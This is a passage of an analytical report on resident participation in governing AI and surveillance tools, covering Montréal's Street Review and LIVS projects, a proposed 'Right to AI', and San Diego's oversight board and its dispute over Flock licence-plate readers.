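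*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied the idea behind WeBuildAI to hypothetical dilemmas for self-driving cars before the food project's final paper appeared. Researchers have continued to use WeBuildAI as an example. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that participation can align an algorithm's results with local values, but also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda count as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's models, though its researchers ran their own systems centrally and did not try the vote. Procaccia still taught the method at Harvard in spring 2026, under the name "virtual democracy", and the results in his lecture came from the test on past donations.

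## Street images rated by residents in Montréal

The Pittsburgh project recruited mainly people who ran, supplied or drove for a food charity. Researchers in Montréal instead recruited residents with different experiences of public space through community organisations, and asked them to rate pictures of streets. Rashid Mushkani, who studies urban planning at the Université de Montréal, brought this work together in a doctoral thesis in July 2026.

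The thesis draws on Benjamin's account of how technical classification can reproduce racial hierarchies, and on Costanza-Chock's argument that the people a design affects should have power over it. It presents Street Review, a tool that predicts how different groups of residents would rate a street, and LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), a collection of residents' judgments for retraining an image generator. Mushkani led the studies behind both, so nearly all the evidence comes from one research group assessing its own work.

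Mushkani imagines a borough deciding which junctions and pavements to rebuild first for older people, wheelchair users and parents with pushchairs. A colour-coded map of "inclusive" streets would make the decision easier, but someone has to choose whose idea of a good street the colours represent.

### How residents judged the streets

The team contacted more than 100 community organisations in 2023 and interviewed 28 residents. The residents used over 600 adjectives to describe streets, which the team grouped into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Inclusivity meant roughly whether different people would feel safe and welcome. Twelve residents then rated pictures. The thesis presents the interviews and the ratings as two studies, but they are not independent evidence because both drew on the same pool of recruits.

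Groups emphasised different things in the interviews. Inclusivity and social acceptance made up 20% of the themes that the team recorded for LGBTQ residents, but only 9% for people with impaired mobility. The other two groups compared were older people and young adults. The team did not compare racial groups, although race is Benjamin's main subject and the Maison d'Haïti, a Haitian community centre, had helped with recruitment.

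The pictures showed 20 streets from 60 viewpoints, and residents scored them from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). To study agreement, the team had residents score one set of pictures alone, discuss them in groups of three to five, and then settle on a group score. Mushkani measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives each picture the same score and about 0 if two people's scores for one picture are no more alike than their scores for different pictures.

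Residents agreed more about how attractive a street was than about how inclusive it was. Their agreement about accessibility was moderate. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven pictures on 12 criteria. Agreement about which streets were "inclusive" or "practical" was close to zero or negative.

Some of the disagreement was between groups. Older men, young women and people with impaired mobility gave the same places lower typical scores for inclusivity than other groups did. But the 12 raters belonged to six overlapping groups, so one or two people could largely determine a group's score.

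The four criteria also measured different things. Streets that scored well for accessibility tended to score well for inclusivity (correlation 0.55), but practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated (−0.05). A single average could therefore give a practical but ugly street the same score as an attractive but impractical one.

Agreement rose on all four criteria after discussion, though it remained lower for inclusivity than for aesthetics. People noticed new details, changed their minds about what a criterion meant and revised their scores. However, group scores usually agree more than individual ones even without discussion, because individual differences partly cancel out. If two people's scores correlate at 0.3, the average scores of two groups of four will correlate at about 0.63.

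Mushkani writes that the group scores were not simple averages, and acknowledges that compromise, tiredness or silence could also produce agreement. Comparing each group's agreed scores with the average of its members' earlier scores would help show how much the conversation added.

### From 12 raters to a map of the city

Residents could not rate every street in Montréal, so the team trained a model to predict their ratings. The team took 250 frames at each of the 60 viewpoints, turning the camera in a full circle, and gave every frame the ratings for that viewpoint. This produced 15,000 training pictures, but they came from only 60 independently rated places.

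One program divides each picture into parts and keeps nine types, including pavements, buildings, walls, fences and vegetation. A second program uses these parts to predict 28 scores, one on each of the four criteria for each of the six groups and for everyone together. People are not among the nine types, so the second program has little information about who uses a street. It relied most on pavements and buildings, even though the residents who defined inclusivity had talked about acceptance and cultural representation.

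The team measured accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average rating)

Street Review scored 0.89 on viewpoints that the team had held back from training, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1 and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. Its squared errors were therefore 11% of those from guessing the average. But the test covered only nine of the 60 viewpoints (15%), and other viewpoints on the same streets could have been in the training data. Mushkani describes holding back whole streets as a stronger test.

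The team then applied the model to about 45,000 pictures from Mapillary, an open collection of street photographs. That is 750 pictures for every place residents had rated. No resident rated the Mapillary pictures, so the figure of 0.89 does not show how accurate the city map is.

The map shows higher inclusivity in central districts such as Ville-Marie and Outremont and around large parks, and lower inclusivity in many outlying areas. Most predictions fall in the middle of the scale. These streets may have both good and bad features, but a model trained to reduce squared errors also tends to make middling predictions when it has little information.

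Some errors come from dark, blurred or distorted photographs. The team kept these because removing them would have left gaps in the map, and coverage was already uneven. The other main problem is that a still picture, however good the camera, cannot record noise, harassment or what a street is like at night. Mushkani found that poor pictures explained some of the residents' disagreements, but residents still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were clear.

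Mushkani recommends using the map to choose streets to visit and discuss further, and rules out using it for enforcement or to rank neighbourhoods without residents' interpretation. These limits are sensible. Another risk is that officials will consult the predicted scores of "people with impaired mobility" instead of asking people with impaired mobility. For something visible, such as a broken pavement, an inspection like those in Kansas City would be better evidence than a prediction of residents' opinions.

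### Teaching an image generator what residents prefer

Planners can also use AI to make pictures of streets and squares that do not exist yet, for example to show residents what a new one might look like. Image generators learn mostly from pictures on the internet, so they may leave out local features or repeat stereotypes about who belongs in public places.

LIVS was a two-year attempt to correct this with 30 community organisations. Residents proposed 634 concepts for a good public space. The team and participants reduced these to 35 and then to six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They considered each concept's importance and local relevance as well as how often people had mentioned it, so needs that few people share had a better chance of being included.

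Participants wrote 440 descriptions of public places, and a language model added 2,910 more. The team fed these to Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and kept 13,462 of the resulting pictures. Eighteen people then compared the pictures in pairs. For each pair, they were shown three of the six criteria and, for each one, moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. This produced 37,710 usable comparisons.

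Mushkani calls the aim pluralistic alignment, which means fitting an AI system to several sets of values without merging them into one. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of it in 2024. An image generator asked for a public square could offer several different designs, adapt the design to a chosen group, or produce each kind in proportion to how many residents want it. Street Review comes closest to the second form because it makes separate predictions for six groups.

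The team tuned the generator with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with the original model. For a preferred picture w and a rejected picture l, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(w) ÷ p₀(w)) − ln(p(l) ÷ p₀(l))])

p is the probability that the new model produces a picture, and p₀ is the probability that the original model does. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the original.

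Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred picture 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.75 times as likely, the first ratio becomes twice the second. If β is 1, σ then rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. Image generators cannot easily calculate these probabilities, so their version of DPO instead uses how well each model removes noise from a picture.

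DPO needs one winner and one loser for each pair, but residents had judged each pair on three criteria, so the team took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose a resident prefers one picture for comfort and invitingness, and the other for accessibility because it shows a ramp. The first picture wins by two to one, and the training data record the picture with the ramp as the worse one. The team also trained a single model on the judgments of all 18 people, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers had given each participant a separate model with a vote.

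LIVS collected several sets of values but merged them during training, as Mushkani acknowledges. The team left neutral answers out of the training labels and counted them only when it tested the tuned model.

### What the neutral answers mean

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports on a workshop where 25 residents compared pictures from the tuned and original models, making 2,100 judgments.

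| Residents' choice | Judgments | Share of all | Share of decided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 700 | 33% | 70% |
| Original model | 300 | 14% | 30% |
| Neither | 1,100 | 52% | – |

Residents chose the tuned model 70% of the time when they had a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons, because they usually had no preference. If each neutral answer counted as half a vote for each model, the tuned model would get 60%. A city that advertised only the 70% figure would exaggerate how much difference the tuning made.

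Mushkani gives the 70% a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. That calculation assumes the judgments are independent, but each resident made 84 on average. A few people with strong tastes could have shifted the result, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The tuning worked best for comfort and invitingness, which had more training data, while neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity. The tuned model often drew clearer walkways and seating, but it did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages, which matter most to people whom streets already exclude.

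Two participants who joined after the workshops on criteria showed no clear preference for either model. Two people are too few to prove anything, but residents who helped choose the criteria may notice an improvement more readily than others. A test with people who took no part in the project would help settle this.

Mushkani argues that the city should respond to neutral answers by holding a public discussion, looking for other evidence or limiting how it uses the pictures. On this view, tuning the model further would be wrong because residents may not share a single preference for it to learn.

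The neutral answers are a good reason not to claim that residents endorse the tuned model, but they are weaker evidence that residents disagree with one another. Suppose ten people compare two pictures of a square. If all ten answer "neither", they agree, and the pictures may look alike. If five choose each picture, the residents are evenly divided but give no neutral answers. A city that held discussions wherever neutral answers were common would discuss the first case and overlook the second.

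The team looked for other explanations. Neutral answers were more common when the pictures looked alike or were of poor quality, and less common when people had written the descriptions. For inclusivity and diversity, many neutral answers remained even when the pictures were clear and different. Mushkani takes this as a sign that values are contested, but participants also said that inclusivity was hard to judge from a picture. For example, a picture of a square cannot show whether guards tell teenagers to leave, and discussing the picture would not reveal it either.

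Mushkani allows for this by suggesting different responses to different patterns, such as rewriting the descriptions or not using pictures as evidence about inclusivity. The evaluation used one neutral answer both for people who found two pictures equally good and for people who could not tell. Using two buttons instead would have separated the causes more directly.

Preferences also don't always reveal harms. When given a description of a safe place, the generator sometimes added police or security guards. This may reassure some residents, but people whom the police stop more often may feel less safe. Mushkani therefore proposes a separate check for pictures that represent safety through policing or include one disabled person merely as a sign of diversity.

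### The Right to AI

The tools do not settle who decides how a city uses them. Mushkani proposes a "Right to AI", which would entitle people to help govern the AI systems that shape their lives, and to contest, revise or shut them down. Existing rights to an explanation or an appeal mostly help someone after a decision. The Right to AI would also give residents power over a system's purpose before the city builds or buys it.

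For systems that affect public space, the city would have to tell residents when it uses AI and publish documents they can understand. Residents would have a say in the systems' goals and could challenge their results. The city would also have to limit the reuse of data residents supply and show differences between groups that an average would hide.

Standing panels of 12 to 18 residents would do much of the work, meeting every three months. The city would pay the members and select most of them to reflect the population. Each panel would keep a "value register" of the criteria that residents broadly agree on and those they still dispute. Accessibility scores might then serve as a benchmark for repairs, while questions about inclusivity would be discussed. The city would have to pass a checkpoint at each of five stages.

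| Stage | Decision | Example of a reason to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whether to start designing a system | The plan reduces disputed values to one score |
| Design | Whether to build or buy it | Residents have no way to challenge it |
| Implementation | Whether to run a pilot | Outside auditors cannot examine it |
| Deployment | Whether to continue or expand | Staff use it for an unapproved purpose |
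| Maintenance | Whether to renew, change or end it | The city or the data have changed |

Contracts would make these checks enforceable. A supplier would have to state what the city may and may not use the system for, open its documentation and logs to independent auditors, and let the city pause or stop using the system. Mushkani would bar cities from buying systems they cannot inspect. The city would also need separate authorisation, with legal safeguards, before it could use street scores for enforcement.

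Residents could ask for a correction, contest a particular map or picture, object to a use the city had not approved, or demand a review of the whole system. Mushkani (2025), in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, suggests a way to decide when complaints about generated pictures should oblige the city to act:

mandate score = s × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) × r × q

Here s is the severity of the harm, n is the number of people who report it, r is how representative they are and q is the quality of their evidence. The values of s, r and q range from 0 to 1, and τ determines how quickly extra reports stop adding weight. Suppose ten people report a serious problem with good evidence, so that s and q are both 0.8, and τ is 10. If r is 0.5, the score is 0.20, which is above a suggested threshold of 0.12. If r is 0.25, the score is 0.10 and the city does not have to act.

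The representativeness term is meant to stop a small, vocal group from dominating. But if the city compares the complainants with its whole population, ten wheelchair users could score low because they all use wheelchairs. That would work against Costanza-Chock's aim of prioritizing the people a design harms most. The city could avoid this by comparing the ten with other wheelchair users instead.

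Mushkani tested the scheme on 240 simulated reports, with no residents involved. Changing the wording given to the generator typically fixed a problem within two to four days, but the problem came back in 21 to 38% of cases. Editing the training data took about two weeks, and 18% of problems came back. This trade-off between speed and durability is plausible, but the figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

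Residents would have less power under the proposed procedure than under the right as defined. A panel could block a project at the framing stage if, for instance, the plan reduced disputed values to one score without justification. Once a pilot was running, the panel could recommend suspending it, but other officials would decide. Amsterdam's Participation Council had similar influence when it advised the city to stop Smart Check.

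The five stages came from a literature review and four workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. Mushkani acknowledges that the workshops did not include ordinary residents and that the procedure still needs testing in practice. Smaller cities might struggle to pay for panels and audits, so Mushkani would reserve the strictest requirements for systems with the greatest effects.

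*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* reports no city decision based on Street Review or LIVS, but it describes a hypothetical city that uses both. Planners there use the map to help choose which parts of a street to make more accessible, and they show residents generated pictures of possible designs. If people in an area with few photographs complain that the map misrepresents them, the panel can recommend a pause. The city would then return to an earlier version or stop using the map until a review is complete. Only a real trial could show whether a city with a repair budget would wait for that review.

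## Camera streetlights and resident oversight in San Diego

The resident panels that Mushkani proposes resemble a board that San Diego created in 2022. Under city law, the police must explain a surveillance technology to this board of volunteers before the City Council votes on it. The board opposed a network of cameras and licence-plate readers in 2023, and in 2025 it wanted the plate readers switched off, but the council approved the technology both times. In November 2026 the council voted to end the whole network.

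### A traffic project with cameras

San Diego had already abandoned one camera network. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, and it began installing 3,200 of them in 2017. The stated goals were to save energy and money and to improve parking and traffic, according to *San Diego City Council backs the return of smart streetlights* (Wray, 2023). The city's Sustainability Department had proposed the project, and the police took well over a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that PANA reposted. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras.

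Police began using the streetlight video in 2018, including to investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. One camera also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and the footage helped convict the deputy. In 2020 police sought streetlight footage 35 times as evidence against people protesting the murder of George Floyd, the local news site OB Rag (2023) reported.

Residents learned of the cameras in 2019. More than 30 community organisations formed a coalition, TRUST SD, and wrote a law to control the city's use of surveillance, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Surveillance Technology Now Under City Council Oversight* (2022). Lilly Irani, who had earlier helped build Turkopticon, is a member of the coalition.

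The city's first proposal, made by the Sustainability Department in January 2020, covered only streetlight data. A council committee unanimously rejected it and asked for rules on surveillance technology in general, according to a later City of San Diego draft ordinance. The coalition presented its own draft that July. By late summer the cameras were off on Mayor Kevin Faulconer's orders, and in November the council unanimously backed the proposed law (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*).

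The law took almost two more years to pass. In June 2022 the council voted 5–4 for two late changes that the police wanted, San Diego Reader reported. One exempted city staff assigned to federal task forces, and the other capped at $15,000 the legal fees a successful claimant could recover. The council gave its final, unanimous approval on 2 August 2022.

### What the ordinance requires

The Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance is one of several American local laws that require public disclosure and a council vote on police surveillance. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) contains the amended text. The ordinance covers software and devices that collect or analyse information about identifiable people or groups, including plate readers, face recognition and body-worn cameras. It also covers software that forecasts crime, so the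 police would need the council's approval to use a product like PredPol.

A department must first hold a public meeting in every council district where it plans to use the technology. It then publishes a 12-part impact report that covers topics such as the technology's purpose, locations, cost, alternatives and record elsewhere. The report must describe the data and the logic of any algorithm, and consider whether the technology could disproportionately affect marginalised communities. The department also proposes a use policy, which becomes legally enforceable if the council adopts it.

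The Privacy Advisory Board has 90 days to respond. By majority vote, it can recommend approval, recommend approval with changes, object, or take no position. The council must consider this advice but can reject it. To approve a technology, the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

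The police must report on each approved technology every year. The board again advises the council, which decides whether to keep, change or rescind the policy. Someone whose data the city has misused can sue for at least $1,000, but only after giving the city 30 days to correct the violation.

The board is on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, like Amsterdam's Participation Council, because the City Council can overrule it. San Diego's ordinance gives residents more information and a yearly public decision, but no veto. The coalition came closer to partnership when it drafted the ordinance, although the City Council could still amend it without the coalition's consent.

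### The board's advice and the council's decisions

In March 2023 the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers, at a cost of $3.5 million. A plate reader photographs every passing vehicle and records its plate number, make, colour and distinguishing marks, such as bumper stickers, in a searchable database. San Diego kept these records for 30 days unless investigators needed them for longer. Ubicquia supplied the cameras and Flock Safety the plate-reading system.

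| Date | Who voted | Decision on the plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Board | Reject the proposal (6–0) |
| 1 August 2023 | Council | Approve it (6–3) |
| 5 November 2025 | Board | Stop using them until the police make changes |
| 9 December 2025 | Council | Keep using them (5–3) |
| 30 April 2026 | Board | Reject continued use until the police make changes (unanimous) |
| 16 November 2026 | Council | Stop using them (7–0) |

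In 2023 the board's main complaint was that the police had left out too much information. KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says 'no' to streetlight camera plan* (2023) quotes board member Pegah Parsi as saying the board did not know how the supplier would share data with other police forces. Tamrat, writing for the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, reported that outside agencies later accessed the plate data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation, between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. Police chief Scott Wahl later called it "an honest miss" that the police and Flock had quickly corrected, KPBS (2025) reported.

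The council also weakened the ordinance. In August 2023 it gave departments three more years, until September 2026, to get approval for technology they already had. The exemptions it added in early 2024 included security cameras at city buildings and databases run by other agencies. Axios (2024) reported that the majority argued the law had forced the city to review uncontroversial tools such as employee key cards. Seth Hall of TRUST SD called the proposed changes "a wrecking ball", according to Government Technology.

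The amended ordinance also excludes software that police use to analyse data from approved technology. This could be a serious gap, because police can use new software to learn much more about people without changing the cameras. They would still need approval to use the cameras for a purpose that the policy does not describe.

Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains that city departments decide for themselves whether a tool counts as surveillance technology. That spring the police had a contract for Nova, another Flock product, that nobody had told the board about. A city attorney said it was only a trial and did not need the board's review. The board's chair, Tim Blood, asked for a formal role in such decisions, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Without that role, a department can avoid the board by deciding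 that the law does not apply.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's 2025 advice was more conditional than its first rejection. In *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025), the board wanted written assurance from Flock that nobody else had accessed the data, and a proper response to residents' complaints. It also noted that nobody at the city seemed to be reviewing Flock's security audits, and that the audit Flock had supplied did not cover privacy. An earlier draft had recommended approving the readers on condition that the police made the changes, but in the final version the board wanted the readers off until the police had made those changes.

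The council kept the license plate readers, but the board influenced how the police used their technology. After the board gave its advice in April 2025, the police introduced quarterly audits and required officers to enter a case number or similar reference for each use, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025). These changes make misuse easier to detect, though they would not satisfy residents who objected to the database itself.

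### Stolen cars, murders and false comparisons

The police had substantial evidence that the readers were useful. By December 2025, they credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations, which led to over 420 arrests and the recovery of at least 20 guns and 440 stolen vehicles. The recovered property was worth $5.8 million, more than the $3.5 million the police had expected the cameras to cost. By October 2026, Wahl said, the readers had helped in over 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders.

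These figures do not show how many cases the police would have solved anyway. Some stolen cars turn up without a plate reader, and plate data used in an investigation may only confirm other evidence. The board raised a similar problem with a police figure of 11 homicides, asking how many homicides there were in a year, since 11 would be a large share of 20 but a small share of 100.

The police also said that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. Thefts might have fallen without the readers, and the figure includes no comparison with similar places that lacked them. The city could have learned more by installing the cameras in a random order and comparing districts that had them with districts that did not yet have them. Even PredPol's trial in Los Angeles, for all its weaknesses, allowed a comparison, because officers used a different map on some days.

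### Who bore the risk

A plate reader records everyone who drives past, so how often people appear in the database depends partly on where the cameras are. Someone who lives beside a camera on the only main road out of a neighbourhood may appear every day. The ordinance requires the police to report where they use each technology, by council district or police area, and whether it disproportionately affects certain groups.

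A better measure of this than the number of cameras would be how often police searched for drivers from each district, and how many of those searches produced evidence of a crime. A camera on a commuter road mostly records people who live elsewhere, and the greater harm comes when an officer searches for a particular car. If searches for drivers from one district produced evidence much less often, the police might be suspecting its residents too readily.

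Residents' testimony describes another harm, though it cannot establish which neighbourhoods the readers recorded most. Tamrat reported particular concern in Black and Latino communities that were already heavily policed. Henry Foster, who chaired the council's budget committee, said his conversations with residents often ended in tears and that some people were scared to leave home. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), another reposted Union-Tribune article, connects the growing opposition with the Trump administration's immigration raids.

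Wahl maintained that other agencies could not access the city's data. If he was right, immigrants were avoiding trips because of a risk that the police had already removed. But the unauthorised access of 2023–24 gave immigrants reason to doubt such assurances, and the board pointed out that the city had no practical way to check independently who could see data on the supplier's servers.

### The council changes its mind

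The readers seemed secure as late as June 2026, when the council passed a budget that kept them. But on 21 October, its budget committee voted 4–0 to end their use. One of the four, Kent Lee, had supported the readers in 2025 but now cited residents' fear that the data could be used against them. Ending the programme over the mayor's veto would require six of the council's nine votes.

Then it emerged that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said its internal affairs unit had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that the policy allowed this. Two more council members withdrew their support, giving opponents a veto-proof majority, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Mayor Todd Gloria,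 who had defended the readers, said he would not veto the decision.

On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. Nearly all police officers lost access by noon the next day, and that Friday Flock confirmed it had disconnected its service.

The board's advice alone cannot explain this reversal, since the council had rejected much the same advice 11 months earlier. The council also went further than the board, which in April had accepted the streetlight cameras along with 52 other police technologies (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). The immigration raids, the tracking case and years of campaigning seem to have mattered more.

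The ordinance still helped because it required the council to vote publicly on the readers every year and let the council stop their use by withdrawing approval. Campaigners therefore did not have to wait for the contract to end or persuade the police to give up the readers. Residents could try to win over elected officials each year, but the decision remained with the council.

### Oakland, and the case against oversight boards

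Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission before San Diego had a board, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Oakland's system the "golden standard" for community control, according to Gizmodo. Both bodies are advisory, so the main difference would be how seriously each city's council takes the advice. If a council usually follows its board, the police have good reason to negotiate with the board and fix a proposal before the council votes. In San Diego, the police could lose 6–0 at the board and still win 6–3 at the council six weeks later. An advisory board's power can therefore vary considerably between cities with similar laws.

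Critics of San Diego's board had a fair point about delay. Cities Today reported that by mid-2023 no technology had completed the full review, and that without more time the city might have had to suspend tools it used every day. The board's volunteers cannot quickly review dozens of technologies, and the city has no paid professional privacy staff to help them. But the plate readers, which were far more controversial than most purchases, went from proposal to approval in about five months. The 90-day limit also prevents the board from blocking a purchase by doing nothing.

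The claim that the board speaks for activists is harder to support. It unanimously approved an armoured police vehicle in April 2026, and its conditions for the plate readers were much milder than the coalition's demand to remove them. Some residents accused it of being too soft on the police. Its members also did not always agree. In 2023 two of them drafted an opinion in favour of the police proposal, though they missed the vote, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). Still, the people who address such a board are unlikely to be typical of residents. A survey of randomly chosen residents would have been a better guide to public opinion, including the views of people whose cars the police had recovered.

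The first camera network is the strongest argument for a review. The city approved it to manage traffic and save energy, but nobody asked residents whether the police should have the video, so the dispute over police access began only after the cameras were up. An earlier review might have led to a ban on police access, or to strict rules that most residents could accept. Either could have saved the $30 million system, which the city switched off about three years after installation began.

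## How much power participants get

San Diego's campaigners eventually won a public vote on whether the city should keep its plate readers. People who help design AI systems seldom influence a decision that large. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. They placed each project on a scale much like Arnstein's ladder, from consulting participants to letting them own the process, and found that most projects only consulted them.

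| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the type of model, its inputs, its goal or its thresholds | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the papers were selected. Delgado and colleagues included only papers about the design of an AI system, so they might have missed projects that ended with residents rejecting the system. The two eights are better evidence, because the selection criteria didn't exclude projects in which participants chose a system's purpose or adjusted its model.

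Contact was usually brief as well. Researchers asked people about their preferences or values in 68 projects, using methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, but did so only once in 57 of them. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours" and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues think a token exercise can be worse than nothing if it replaces a real say.

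Their papers came from computing conferences and covered fields such as education and health care as well as public services, so the counts do not show how often cities share power. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) describe public-sector practice as unsystematic, with large differences in how much influence people have on the final decision. Their paper, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, is a proposal for a research workshop, not a survey of agencies. Organisers have traditionally counted the people who came, noted how diverse they were, or surveyed their trust in the technology. A project in Boston instead documented the changes officials made to their plans after hearing from the public, which is a better measure of influence.

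### Unpaid work and decisions already made

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that people already take part in machine learning on a vast scale, mostly without pay and often without knowing it. Drivers who use Google Maps supply data on their movements, which it uses to predict traffic, and people label data when they classify photographs to pass a website's security check. A design workshop can take people's work in the same way, as Costanza-Chock also complained.

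They respond that participation should be treated as work, with consent, a way to opt out, and pay. The Pittsburgh researchers paid their participants. Payment makes the exchange fairer but doesn't give participants more influence, and opting out is unrealistic for someone who has to hand over her records to get welfare. The objection applies less to 311, because a person who reports a fallen tree wants the city to use the information.

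A more serious charge is that officials use participation as cover for decisions they have already made, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". For instance, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them can listen and change nothing. Sloane and colleagues recommend long-term partnerships and a searchable database of failed designs, including failures of participation. Delgado and colleagues want each project to specify how much decision-making power participants will have. Officials could still ignore residents' advice, but residents would know beforehand whether they were advising or deciding, and could decline to take part.

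Even a project that participants control can end up serving someone else. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace such co-option back to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial officials governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. They also worry about a modern project, in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online to improve machine translation for African languages. The participants voted on their own agendas and produced benchmarks for 39 languages, but companies with more data and computing power could still use that work to build products, and might profit from it more than the speakers do.

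Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against co-option. They recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then refused to give companies the recordings. Their rules require any technology built from the data to directly benefit Māori. Control over data is a strong defence against co-option when people can withhold something a company needs. Residents rarely have that power over a city, because police forces and welfare offices collect their records whether or not they agree.

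Birhane and colleagues also argue that when the state uses coercion, citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account through democratic institutions, and that a workshop cannot replace this accountability. This is a good reason for an elected council to keep the final vote on police cameras. But elections offer less protection to welfare claimants, who are a small minority of voters.

### Who is missing, and what it costs to find them

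In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leaders chose the participants, often by asking whoever was easy to reach. Only six projects recruited through an established relationship with a community. Birhane and colleagues add that every invitation leaves somebody out, typically the worst-off, such as people who read poorly, have no spare time or do not know the right people.

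Random selection avoids favouring the organiser's friends, but it can miss a small group. Suppose 5% of a city's adults receive welfare. A panel of 15 people chosen at random, about the size that Mushkani proposes, has a 46% chance of containing no claimants (0.95¹⁵). The city could reserve seats for claimants. The panel would then no longer mirror the population, but that seems worthwhile for a fraud model.

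Project teams often lack the time to recruit participants carefully. The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had to publish quickly and find new funding, and those in companies had to meet management's targets. One researcher said that people who took part in every decision would not "have a life to live". A city could instead involve residents when it chooses the system's purpose and again before launch, with short surveys in between. Early advice can also save money. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check about a year before the pilot, and the city would have avoided the cost of the pilot if officials had listened.

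### When the city buys a model made elsewhere

Local participation is harder when the city did not build the system. Saxena and colleagues note that most agencies lack the capacity to build AI systems and often buy them from private companies. The developer of a general language model chooses its training data and main design before the city becomes a customer, so residents cannot set its goals as the Pittsburgh participants did for their system. *Participatory AI* (2025) argues that participatory design must change in response to large models. Delgado and colleagues doubt that letting people comment on one element, such as a performance measure, gives them a say in how a developer collects data or what a large model is for.

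Residents can still influence how a city uses a model. If a city wants to buy one to summarise caseworkers' notes, claimants could test it on invented notes and check whether it presents a missed appointment as a sign of dishonesty. They could also ask the city to keep the summaries out of fraud investigations, or not to buy the model.

Saxena and colleagues suggest contracts that would require a supplier to hold public workshops or include residents in testing. Amsterdam asks suppliers, under its procurement strategy, to show how they will involve citizens, though the city was still working out how to judge their answers. A contract gives residents power only if the city is prepared to reject a supplier that refuses the terms, which may be difficult for a small city dealing with a very large company. Laws can also help, and by 2021 at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed surveillance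 ordinances like the one San Diego later adopted.

### Why others cannot speak for benefit claimants

When project teams cannot reach the people a system affects, they often use stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing children, actors playing patients, and employees speaking for whole demographic groups. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people can guess the views of those affected. They ran three online studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

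In the first study, participants considered 36 versions of an AI program that would decide welfare applications. Each version was one to six weeks faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more applicants. For each one, participants gave a number from 0 (they definitely wanted a public servant to handle the application) to 100 (they definitely wanted the AI). About half answered for themselves. Among the others, welfare claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and non-claimants answered as they thought claimants would.

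The second study repeated this in Britain with 20 versions. About half the participants received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and the rest did not. Participants who guessed the other group's views earned 3p for each answer within five points of that group's real average.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
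| Wait for a decision by a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
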